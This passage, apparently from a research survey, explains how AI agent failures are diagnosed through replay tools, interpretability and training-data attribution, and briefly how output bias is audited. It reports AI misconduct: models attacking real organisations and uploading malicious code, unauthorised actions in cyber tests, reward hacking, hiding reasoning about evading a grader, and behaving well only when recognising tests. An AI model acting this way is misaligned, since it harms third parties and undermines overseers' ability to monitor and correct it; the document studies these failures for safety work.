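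The researchers annotated 170 failed runs by hand, which took 62.5 hours, and compared AgentRx with a model that read the trace without the extra evidence:

| Kind of run | Failures | Median steps | Correct step, model alone | Correct step, AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud service incidents | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
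| Mixed tasks from earlier datasets | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The AgentRx column gives the best result from several settings for each kind of run, so a user who had to choose one setting in advance would probably do slightly worse. The high scores for cloud incidents are largely due to the short runs, where even a random guess is often right.

More evidence can also mislead. In one run, the coordinating agent wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and based its plan on that. AgentRx's log highlighted a safety filter that blocked the agent much later, at step 51, and the model identified the block as the cause when it was a symptom.

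### What the labels measure

These scores are calculated as if the annotators' labels were correct, but annotators often disagree. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) had three people independently annotate 536 failures of multi-agent systems. All three chose the same step in 74 per cent of cases, but they agreed on both the step and the full description of the error in only 39 per cent. A fourth person then settled each case, and in 100 of them the final annotation matched none of the first three. Labels can also differ between datasets. Barke and colleagues describe a run in which the agents recovered from the error labelled decisive in Who&When, and failed only after one of them later invented a file path.

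Naagarajan and Streif also found that a rule that always names the last step, without reading the run, matched the label 67 to 96 per cent of the time on three sets of failures. All three came from the researchers' own collection, in which agents served simulated airline and retail customers. The result does not hold for test sets in general, since the same rule scores 12 per cent on Who&When's hand-built systems. But on Who&When's automatically generated systems, always naming the second step, again without reading the run, is right 26 per cent of the time, about the same as the original paper's best method.

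Picking the last step worked so well because of how the researchers defined the label. Most of their agents failed by giving up while the task could still be completed, for instance by passing the customer to a human. No single action had ruined these runs, so by convention the researchers labelled the step where the agent gave up, which was usually the last. They then replayed 596 failures to look for a step after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result, and found one in only 66 (11 per cent). In a separate group of 38 failures that did have such a step, the best rule based on position alone was right 44 per cent of the time, compared with 42.5 per cent for random guessing in these short runs.

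A method can therefore match the labels by learning the annotators' conventions without learning how agents fail. If a failure had no point of no return, there may also be no single decisive step. Asking which change would have led to success is more useful, because an investigator can test the answer.

### ReplayRCA and the paired placebo

In October 2026 Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, turned that question into a test for AI models. A model reads a failed run, names one step and proposes one replacement action. It cannot write instructions to the agent, so it can help only through what the action does or reveals. The score is called *causal repair*:

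causal repair = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a)

Here t is the chosen step, a′ is the replacement action and a is the agent's original action. Yⱼ is 1 if the agent completes the task in continuation j and 0 otherwise, and k is the number of continuations for each action, which is five. The part after the minus sign is the *paired placebo*, for which the agent restarts from the same step but with its original action. As with a placebo in a drug trial, this control includes the whole procedure except the treatment, which here is the replacement action.

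The placebo matters because agents often recover by themselves. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs from randomly chosen steps without correcting anything, 27.7 per cent of the continuations succeeded. Without a placebo, a useless diagnosis would have received credit for those successes.

Suppose the agent succeeds in four of five continuations with the replacement and in none of five with its original action. Causal repair is 80% − 0% = +80 percentage points. If the replacement made no difference, all four successes would fall among the five continuations with the replacement only about 2 per cent of the time (5 of 210 possible arrangements), so this result is fairly strong evidence that the replacement did make a difference.

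Now suppose three of five continuations succeed with the replacement and two of five without it. Causal repair is +20 points, but if the five successes were divided at random between the two groups, the replacement group would get at least three half the time, so this is weak evidence that the replacement helped. If the true success rates were 60 and 40 per cent, an investigator would need nearly 100 continuations of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

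Even a gap of 80 points is less trustworthy if the investigator tried dozens of steps before finding it, because each attempt is another chance of a lucky result. A simple check is to repeat the successful replacement with fresh continuations.

### Sixty-two failures in a simulated back office

Canale and Soulis ran the test in OpsWorld, a simulation of an online retailer's back office. Agents look up orders, read policies, pay refunds, send emails and adjust stock. The tasks contain traps, such as two customers with the same name or an outdated policy alongside the current one. To determine whether the agent succeeded, a program compares the final refunds, cancellations, stock and emails with the correct ones. To restore an earlier state, the software repeats every recorded action up to that point and checks that each reply is identical to the original.

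The researchers wanted failures that were stable enough to test. Small models made nearly 800 attempts at the tasks, and 124 ended in a clean failure. The researchers had the agent try each of those tasks twice more, and kept the failure if at least two of the three attempts had failed. They also dropped runs in which the agent, when restarted with its own action, succeeded in more than 20 per cent of continuations. That left 62 failures, with an average of 66 steps. The results therefore apply to persistent failures rather than occasional slips.

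Thirteen models diagnosed the 62 failures. Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, at +51.3 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 40 to 63. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at +32.3. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant, so the ranking is unreliable. It also depends on reasoning effort. Canale and Soulis ran the Claude models below their maximum effort, and Claude Haiku 5.5's score rose to +47.4 when they used the maximum.

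Five of the failures were not repaired by any model in any continuation. Some failures combine several independent mistakes, and replacing one action may not correct them all.

Replays of one 44-step run show how much the result depends on the change a model proposes. The agent had paid compensation for late deliveries, but its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine models replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, against one of five for the placebo. Two others had the agent look up an order nine steps earlier, which led to three successes against none. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the last refund from €2.66 to €12.26. The agent succeeded in none of the continuations with that change and in three of five without it, a causal repair of −60. Someone who only read the diagnosis could not have known that the change would make success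 less likely.

Choosing the last step is a poor strategy here. When Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol choose it every time, the model's score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. (They describe the range of 67 to 96 per cent as a feature of existing test sets, which is broader than what Naagarajan and Streif found.) Agreement with other models is not a good guide either. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model, for 87 per cent of the failures, but ranked eighth in causal repair.

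In a second test, models watched runs as they happened and could replace one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 14.5 points lower on this than on diagnosing the same 62 failures afterwards. The other three models that took both tests showed no significant difference, so it is unclear how common such a gap is.

All of this evidence comes from one simulated business, and a single agent model produced 41 of the 62 failures. The scoring method will probably carry over to other settings better than the scores.

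### Three other replay tools

Other researchers use replay to find causes or repair runs, rather than to compare models that diagnose failures. Their tools differ in what they restore and in what counts as a cause.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) restores the instructions, tool descriptions and all earlier messages that the agent had before a given step. It then has the same model choose that step again many times and measures how often the run still fails. Redoing an early step also redoes all the later ones, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore looks for the *point of commitment*, the last step at which choosing again still significantly changes the outcome. If a malicious message tricks an agent into paying a refund, this is typically the step where the agent decides to pay, rather than the one that sends the payment.

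Steps can also cause a failure jointly. Shah tests this with an artificial run that fails only if two steps both go wrong. Each goes wrong 30 per cent of the time when the model chooses again. The chance of failure is then:

- 1 if both steps stay as recorded
- 0.3 if one stays as recorded
- 0.09 if neither does (0.3 × 0.3)

The two steps together thus raise the chance of failure by 0.91. If an investigator tests each step while keeping the other as recorded, each seems to account for 0.7, and the total of 1.4 is too high. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be fixed. Fixing a step first adds 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21, and fixing it second adds 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Each step's average is 0.455, so the two shares add up to 0.91. Shah's program came close, estimating 0.44 and 0.45. But Shah has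 validated the method only on artificial runs whose causes were known in advance.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests each step of a failed run by replacing it with a lightly edited correction, keeping the earlier steps and recomputing the later ones. It tries three corrections per step and counts the step as responsible if any of them turns failure into success. If two errors both need correcting, neither correction works alone, so the method can miss both steps.

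CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7 per cent, but that figure probably overstates its success. There was no placebo to show how often agents recover by chance. If an agent recovers by chance in a fifth of reruns, three tries would flag a harmless step as a cause about 49 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8³). For the two web-browsing benchmarks, a language model predicted the outcome of each correction, and the agent did not run again. The model that wrote the corrections could also see the right answer, though it was told not to use it directly. On one of those benchmarks, where CausalFlow had repaired 21.9 per cent of failures, hiding the answer lowered that rate by 21 percentage points.

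Luan and colleagues' tool, SymTrace, restarts a multi-agent system and feeds it the recorded replies from models and tools up to a chosen point, then lets everything run live. It stops if any request before that point differs from the recorded one. In tests on 536 failures, 81 per cent of these replays failed in the same way as the original, compared with 68 per cent of complete reruns. The advantage grew with the number of recorded steps SymTrace could reuse, reaching about 26 percentage points at nine or more.

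SymTrace tries to repair a failed run by restarting it at a step with visible symptoms of failure and adding written guidance. A single attempt repaired 20.15 per cent of the failures, while up to three complete reruns repaired 6.90 per cent. Restarting at a random step without guidance repaired 3.73 per cent. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of choosing a good step from the benefit of the guidance. SymTrace also doesn't divide credit between steps.

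| | Causal Agent Replay | CausalFlow | SymTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restores | The agent's full context, with simulated tools | The recorded steps before the one tested | Recorded model and tool replies |
| Changes | The same model chooses the step again | A corrected version replaces the step | The system gets guidance at the step |
| Measures | Change in the chance of failure | Whether any correction leads to success | Whether the new run passes the benchmark's check |
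| When steps interact | Divides credit with Shapley values | Gives each step a separate yes or no | Assigns no shares |

*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes C3, a related method for agents that work in teams. C3 keeps the shared history fixed and samples alternative messages or actions from one agent.

A rerun can succeed even if the original fault remains. In one of Luan and colleagues' tests, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, but the web pages they retrieved lacked the data. In a complete rerun, the agents gave the accepted answer, 30 per cent, but said they had relied on general weather patterns. The researchers also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

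### Where replay stops working

A replay often can't restore the real environment in which the agent ran. If the agent created a customer record in the original run, SymTrace can return the stored message that the record exists, but the record itself may not be in the live system. If it isn't, a later step that looks for it will fail for a new reason. Outside services can also respond differently. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, Wikipedia answered a request in the original run but rejected it in the replay because there had been too many requests. Nobody can undo a payment or an email that a stranger has already acted on, which is one reason to run replays on copies and simulated tools.

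At PocketOS, an investigator who rebuilt the machine would also need an imitation of Railway's interface. Causal Agent Replay can replace a tool's reply, so the investigator could answer the deletion command with "permission denied" and see whether the assistant stops or looks for another token. This would test a safeguard as well as a step in the run, but the result would depend on how accurate the imitation was. The Hugging Face attack would be much harder to replay, because an investigator would need the deactivated research model and would have to recreate the exchanges among hundreds of agents.

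A repair can also succeed without fixing the earliest cause. The customer service agent that skipped the policy at step 5 and paid the wrong amount at step 40 might succeed if the investigator either made it read the policy or corrected the payment. Both changes would score well in ReplayRCA. The company would learn more about how the error began from the first change, and would learn from the second that a check just before payment could have caught it. Neither explains why the model tended to skip the policy, and finding out may require experiments on its activations.

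Organisational causes don't appear in an agent's trace. Replay could show that a token with narrower permissions would have protected PocketOS's database, but not why the company's staff had such a powerful token on the machine. It also couldn't show why OpenAI restarted its tests after the outage in July.

Today, an investigator can use replay on a failure that meets four conditions:

- The trace is complete, and the same model version is still available.
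- The investigator can restore the surroundings from a copy or a faithful simulation.
- A program or a clear rule can tell success from failure.
- The agent fails often enough after a restart for a correction to make a measurable difference.

Replay is well suited to a customer service agent that keeps paying the wrong refund, if the company has a copy of the database. It also suits a coding agent that works in an isolated copy of a project with automatic tests. Naagarajan and Streif restored such projects step by step for 198 failed coding runs. In a check of complete runs, their replays agreed with the benchmark's own scoring in 198 of 203 cases.

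Replay is poorly suited to investigating a destructive command that an agent sends once in 1,000 runs, because nearly every continuation will be harmless whether or not the investigator corrects anything.

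## Tracing a failure inside the model and back to its training

To learn why a model tended to take a faulty step, an investigator with white-box access can examine its activations and the data that trained it. The procedure has five steps:

1. *Reproduce the behaviour* often enough to measure how common it is, and collect good outputs from the same prompts.
2. *Find a version without it*, such as the model before its last round of training.
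3. *Compare the two versions' activations* on the same prompts and list the differences.
4. *Change each difference artificially* and measure whether the behaviour becomes more or less common.
5. *Search the training data and training stages* for whatever produced the difference.

Comparing activations can only identify possible causes of a failure, because training also changes many things inside a model that are unrelated to it. Changing the activations tests whether a possible cause can produce the behaviour. Testing whether particular training data caused the failure also requires retraining the model without that data. Outsiders can do much of this with open-weight models, but they rarely have the training data.

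### Reading activations

In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, each layer's activations for one token are a list of 4,096 numbers. Researchers treat this list as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and have found that many concepts correspond to *directions* in that space. For example, the further a point lies in the direction for French, the more likely the model is to be processing French text.

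A *probe* measures one such direction. Suppose Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 internally distinguishes a live customer database from a test copy:

1. Write several hundred pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the database is live.
2. Run them through the model and save the activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations for each kind of prompt and subtract: d = mean(live) − mean(test).
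4. Score any new activation by multiplying it with d, entry by entry, and adding up the results. A high score indicates "live".
5. Check the scores on prompts that played no part in finding d.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a probe of this kind for *reward hacking*, in which a model satisfies a task's scoring rule without doing what the task's author wanted. The researchers found the direction from simple made-up code examples, then looked up which passages of internet text scored highest on it. One was about manufacturers that design computers to do well in speed tests rather than in ordinary use. Goodfire, which sells interpretability software, reports that the probes also caught cases that a language model reading the chain of thought missed.

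A probe can detect information that the model computes but doesn't use. A high "live" score just before the deletion command at PocketOS would therefore show that the model had some internal sign of live data, but not what determined the command.

Probes also require the investigator to think of the right concept in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* avoids this. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation *a* as a sum of a few directions from a large stock:

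a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a fixed offset, each d is the direction of one *feature*, and each f is that feature's strength at this token. One public autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B has about 131,000 features, and only 64 are active at any token. A person or another language model reads the passages in which a feature is strongest and guesses a label for it, such as "sarcasm". The sum never matches the activation exactly, so it may leave out something that matters.

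### Changing activations

To test whether a feature causes a behaviour, researchers often use *steering*. They add the feature's direction to the activations while the model is writing:

a′ = a + αd

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. If α is too large, the model writes gibberish, so researchers count only coherent answers.

*Activation patching* instead transplants activations from one real run into another. Suppose the model writes a deletion command in 60 per cent of runs when the prompt describes a test copy, and in 10 per cent when it describes a live database:

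1. Run the "live" prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the "test" prompt, but at one layer and one token, insert the saved activation.
3. Measure how often the model now writes the deletion command.
4. Repeat for other layers and tokens.

If one insertion cuts the rate from 60 to 15 per cent, it accounts for (60 − 15)/(60 − 10) = 90 per cent of the difference between the prompts. If another leaves the rate at 60 per cent, the relevant information probably doesn't pass through that point, unless the model also carries it elsewhere.

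Both methods can put a model into states that no ordinary text would produce. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment with a random direction of the same size, to see how much of the effect any disturbance of that size would cause.

### Features behind emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, including claims that AI should enslave humans. This effect, called *emergent misalignment*, suits the five-step procedure well because researchers know which training caused it and can compare versions of the model with and without that training.

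In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) compared GPT-4o's features before and after harmful training, kept those that had changed most, and steered the model with each one. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect, and the researchers could predict from its activity whether a model would show the misaligned behaviour. They also restored normal answers by training the model on a few hundred harmless examples, a useful repair that doesn't require knowing about the feature.

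A university team has since repeated the comparison on models that anyone can download. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and made comparison versions with sound advice from the same fields. On eight open-ended questions, asked 30 times each, the harmful training produced misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time. The comparison versions gave them less than 0.5 per cent of the time. From the features that differed most, the researchers selected 126, mainly by their labels, and used them to steer the comparison versions:

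| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering one feature | Highest rate from harmful training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 25% |

Steering with randomly chosen features from the same pool almost never had this effect, so the effect depended on which features were used. In the three smaller models, random features produced coherent misaligned answers at most 0.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for the selected ones.

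It is harder to show that any one of these features caused the original problem. How much a feature had changed did not predict how well steering with it worked. Steering with the best feature in Gemma 3 produced far more misalignment than the harmful training had. Steering sets a feature to an artificial strength, so its effect may differ from what the feature did in the trained model. Weakening a feature in the misaligned model is a better test of whether it caused the problem. In Gemma 2 and Qwen, weakening the feature that was best at causing misalignment did not reliably remove the misalignment. Weakening other features did, and one in Gemma 2 brought the rate close to 1 per cent.

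Harmful training can also work by weakening useful features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that strengthening some of these features again made misaligned models behave normally. However, weakening many of them in the original model did little to make it misbehave. The behaviour probably depends on several features at once.

### Which features contributed to a particular output

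The comparison needs two closely related models, and an investigator may have only one. It can also overlook a feature that contributes a great deal to the bad output but changed little in training. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, proposed a method that avoids both problems. For each feature they calculate

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

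The first factor uses the gradient g, the rate at which the *loss* on the output changes as the feature's activation changes. The loss is the negative logarithm of the output's probability, so a more likely output has a lower loss. The second factor is how far the activation is above ā, its average over many prompts. Their product, δ, estimates how much the loss would rise if the activation fell back to its average. If a feature is 2 units above average and each unit lowers the loss by 0.2, then δ = 0.4, and returning the feature to its average would make the output about a third less likely (e^−0.4 ≈ 0.67).

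Measuring a feature's effect exactly requires a separate run of the model, so testing every feature in an autoencoder with 2 million of them would take too much compute. The formula estimates all the effects from a single gradient calculation. The estimates are inaccurate when the loss doesn't change in proportion to a feature's strength, so the researchers use them to choose 100 features and then steer the model with those.

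They tried this on two faults. One model gave misaligned answers after training on inaccurate health information, and the other sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. For each fault, they collected pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts (35 pairs for the first and 148 for the second) and looked for features with a higher δ in the bad answers. They compared these with the 100 features whose activations differed most between models. In both cases, more of the features found from the answer pairs changed the behaviour when steered.

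The same feature ranked first for both faults. Strengthening it increased misalignment by 53 per cent and unwanted endorsement by 40 per cent. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it "provocative" because it makes answers aggressive and incendiary, although the ordinary texts that activate it most are long political arguments. The two faults may share a cause, or the feature may push almost any answer to extremes. An investigator could check by measuring the feature's effect on behaviour unrelated to either fault.

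*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from a trait, such as malice, sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) or a tendency to invent facts. A language model writes pairs of instructions, one asking for the trait and the other forbidding it. The *persona vector* is the average difference between the activations produced under the two kinds of instruction. The researchers, several of whom worked with Anthropic, then trained two small open-weight models on many datasets. How far training moved a model's activations along a vector correlated strongly with how much of that trait the model showed afterwards (r = 0.76 to 0.97).

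The vectors could also identify risky training examples in advance, and steering towards a bad trait during training made the model acquire less of it. Most interpretability studies don't attempt such predictions about fixes. However, the correlations with the other traits' vectors were also substantial, at 0.34 to 0.86, so a shift along the sycophancy vector does not prove that sycophancy itself changed.

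### Searching the training data

The most direct way to blame a training example is to remove it, train the model again and see whether the bad output becomes less likely. For a large model this would cost too much even once, so researchers estimate the result with an *influence function*:

influence of z on q ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, q is the output under investigation and n is the number of training examples. ∇L(z) and ∇L(q) give the directions of weight change that would most increase the loss on z and q, respectively. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how steeply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values in each direction. The result estimates how much the loss on q would rise if z had not been in the training data. A large positive value means z made the output more likely.

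For example, suppose a model with one weight learns the average of 100 numbers by minimising half the squared error. The average is 10 and one of the numbers is 30. That number's gradient is 10 − 30 = −20 and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing it would change the weight by −20/100 = −0.2, to 9.8. The true average of the other 99 numbers is 9.798.

Influence functions are much harder to compute for language models, because H has a billion billion entries when a model has a billion weights. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) used approximations to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. Even a perfect calculation describes only small changes near the current weights, and Bae and colleagues (2022) found that in neural networks the estimates often differ from what happens after retraining. If the data contains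 many near-copies of an example, removing one may change almost nothing, even though all of them together caused the output. An investigator should therefore treat the top-ranked examples as leads.

Probes and features can identify possible causes in the training data with less computation. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a version of the open model OLMo 2 7B that, after training on people's preferences between pairs of answers, began to comply with harmful requests it had previously refused. The researchers used probes to find the responsible examples, removed them and retrained the model, which made the behaviour significantly less common.

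Vetter and colleagues ran a similar check and got a different result. They scored a million web pages by how strongly each activated the features that had caused misalignment. The highest-scoring pages included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. When the researchers trained models on such texts, rewritten as answers to questions, at most 4.6 per cent of answers were misaligned, and in that experiment nearly a third of answers were incoherent. Training on these texts thus produced little misalignment, even though they look like a convincing explanation of where the features came from.

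The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers based on the same pages. With this material, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers up to 10.4 per cent of the time, compared with 4.0 per cent for material based on random pages. This suggests that the subject matter contributes something, but so does the way the text is written or laid out. The pages came from a public collection that stood in for the models' secret training data, so the models may not have been trained on them. Without the training experiment, an investigator could easily have reported the villain stories as the source.

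### Finding the stage of training

A developer may not need to find individual training examples if it can identify the change that introduced a fault. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly sycophantic. The chatbot praised bad ideas and encouraged some users' anger and doubts. OpenAI began rolling back the update three days later.

OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, relies on comparing what changed between the versions rather than on activations. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that this had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data, may have contributed. OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly wrong. Automated tests and user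 trials had looked good, and the release process included no test for sycophancy.

That explanation is plausible, and it was enough to justify restoring the old version and adding a test. OpenAI presented it as an early assessment. Its account reports no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

Saved versions from a single training run allow a more controlled comparison. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores for its answers. The run included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it favoured. Later versions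 favoured the grader more often.

The versions come from the same run, so differences in starting weights can't explain the trend. This is good evidence, from behaviour alone, that reinforcement learning strengthened the tendency in this run. It doesn't show which tasks or rewards were responsible, or how large the effect would be in a model that also had safety training.

### Anthropic's revised diagnosis

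Investigators have also used these tools on real accidents. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models in cybersecurity tests had attacked real organisations. The tests' instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning text repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation.

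In September Anthropic revised that diagnosis and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims from the reasoning text alone. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. The investigators used several methods:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Show each reply the model had received, on its own, to a fresh copy of the model | The copy judged 79% to come from real systems; the original reasoning clearly did so for 1% of actions |
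| Add signs that a target is real, then rerun from just before the decision to upload | The reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from 11%; the rate of actions outside the test stayed near 45% |
| State outright that the host is real | No run uploaded the package by the original route; 22% looked for a simulated way to do it |
| Compare activations with those that usually precede words such as "perhaps" | Signs of doubt at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text |
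| Translate activations into sentences with another network | For 44 of the 234 actions whose reasoning called the environment simulated, the translation indicated that it was real |

The first three rows provide the strongest support for the new diagnosis of biased reasoning and recklessness, and they require no access to activations. They show that the model could interpret the evidence correctly in isolation and that moderate signs of danger did not change its actions. The last two rows suggest that the model may have internally represented doubts that it never wrote down. Anthropic calls this evidence weak and warns that the translating network can produce unfounded statements. Readers would need to know how often the network gives the same indication in a genuine simulation before treating the 44 cases as stronger evidence.

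Anthropic also searched Mythos 5's training for the source of the problem and found no single root cause. Some reinforcement learning transcripts contained biased reasoning, but it did not become more common as training went on. Adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced it on a separate test, which supports using them as a remedy but does not establish what caused the problem.

In a second incident, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better when Anthropic and AISI tested them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about whether the models improved because of better training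 or because they were aware of being tested.

Interpretability has helped with that question before. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 per cent on Anthropic's misalignment tests because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal features linked to this recognition, some bad behaviour returned, so relying on the score alone would have led to the wrong diagnosis.

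### Whether the tools earn their cost

A diagnosis is most useful if it predicts what a repair will do. Persona vectors and Goodfire's data filtering passed this test on small models, but Vetter and colleagues' web pages failed it. It is also hard to predict which features will steer a model well, though Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict this. There is less evidence for large production models, partly because their developers seldom publish experiments that remove a suspected cause and retrain the model.

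Independent teams agree to some extent. Three of the four Llama features that Vetter and colleagues found to cause misalignment, and one of the five in Qwen, also appear in earlier work by Arditi and Chen, who selected features differently. But both teams used the same autoencoders, which makes agreement more likely. Stronger evidence comes from work cited in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), in which separately trained misaligned models converged on nearly the same direction. The paper also requires matched random controls, because one direction can mix several concepts. All this agreement concerns a fault that researchers created on purpose, so a better test would be to give several teams the same real accident and compare their reports.

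For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in its scoring system and conceal that objective, then challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, and the team with only black-box access failed. Sparse autoencoders helped, but so did searching the training data, so the result is stronger evidence for white-box access than for any one tool. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 models with implanted behaviours, gave a less favourable result. An AI investigator did best with tools that sent the model many varied prompts, and some methods that worked well on their own didn't help it much.

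Simpler tools for examining a model's internals can also outperform complex ones. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than probes built on sparse autoencoders, and it made research on the autoencoders a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced the team's shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on problems where it could measure practical progress.

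Reading the chain of thought takes even less work, and it has a good record. Anthropic's investigators trusted it and the models' answers to follow-up questions more than resampling or interpretability, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

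But reasoning text can mislead a monitor as well as a person. One of Anthropic's new chain-of-thought monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident when the company tested it on the transcript, because it accepted the argument that the environment was simulated. The text can also omit reasoning. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that during one training episode of Claude Mythos Preview, interpretability tools revealed unwritten reasoning about how to avoid detection by a grader.

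In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) expects such gaps to grow. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. For this reason, and because accident investigations often depend on what a model was processing when it acted, Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months, instead of its older goal of understanding models completely.

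This is a good argument for developing the tools, though it relies more on how models are expected to change than on past diagnoses. For now, it makes sense to start with the reasoning text and controlled reruns, and to examine activations when the text is absent, implausible or contradicted by the model's actions. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that even an investigator with white-box access and strong causal evidence may struggle to explain that evidence to a court.

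Henry searched METR's and OpenAI's reports on the Hugging Face attack for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none. The main model was unavailable even to OpenAI's researchers.

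## Measuring whether outputs are biased

Examining a model's activations can help to explain a bias, but an auditor can detect one from outputs alone. An audit has six steps:

1. *Choose the decision and the groups.* The decision should be one that affects people, such as who gets an interview. The groups should include combinations, because a tool can treat women and Black people well on average and still treat Black women badly.
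2. *Choose the measure* before seeing any results. An auditor who picks from several measures and a dozen groups afterwards can usually find a figure that looks good, or one that looks bad.
3. *Build the test cases.* Past applications show what happened to real people, whose qualifications may differ between groups. Matched pairs hold qualifications constant, but they test only the attribute that the auditor changes.
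4. *Compute the sample size* from the smallest gap that would matter.
5. *Run the cases* under the conditions of real use, with the same instructions, settings and cut-off.
6. *Separate bias from random variation* with a significance test. For a language model, the auditor should also run some cases twice unchanged, to see how often the answer changes by itself.

### Three measures, two of which conflict

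The *selection-rate ratio*, or impact ratio, is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. An auditor can calculate it from the decisions alone.

*Equal error rates* means that people with the same true outcome face the same risk of a wrong decision, whatever their group. A lender meets this standard if applicants who would repay are equally likely to be refused in every group, and applicants who would default are equally likely to be approved in every group.

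Under *calibration within groups*, a score means the same thing in every group. If a model calibrated this way gives some applicants an 80 per cent chance of repaying, 80 per cent of those applicants in each group repay.

Equal error rates and calibration generally can't both hold when *base rates* differ, meaning that the groups differ in how many people would actually repay. Suppose a model gives every applicant a score of either 80 or 20 per cent, and the lender approves everyone with the higher score:

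| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 320 (32%) |
| Approved, with a score of 80% | 500 | 200 |
| Share of the approved who repay | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Share of the refused who would have repaid | 100 of 500 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| **Good payers refused** | **100 of 500 (20%)** | **160 of 320 (50%)** |
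| **Defaulters approved** | **100 of 500 (20%)** | **40 of 680 (6%)** |

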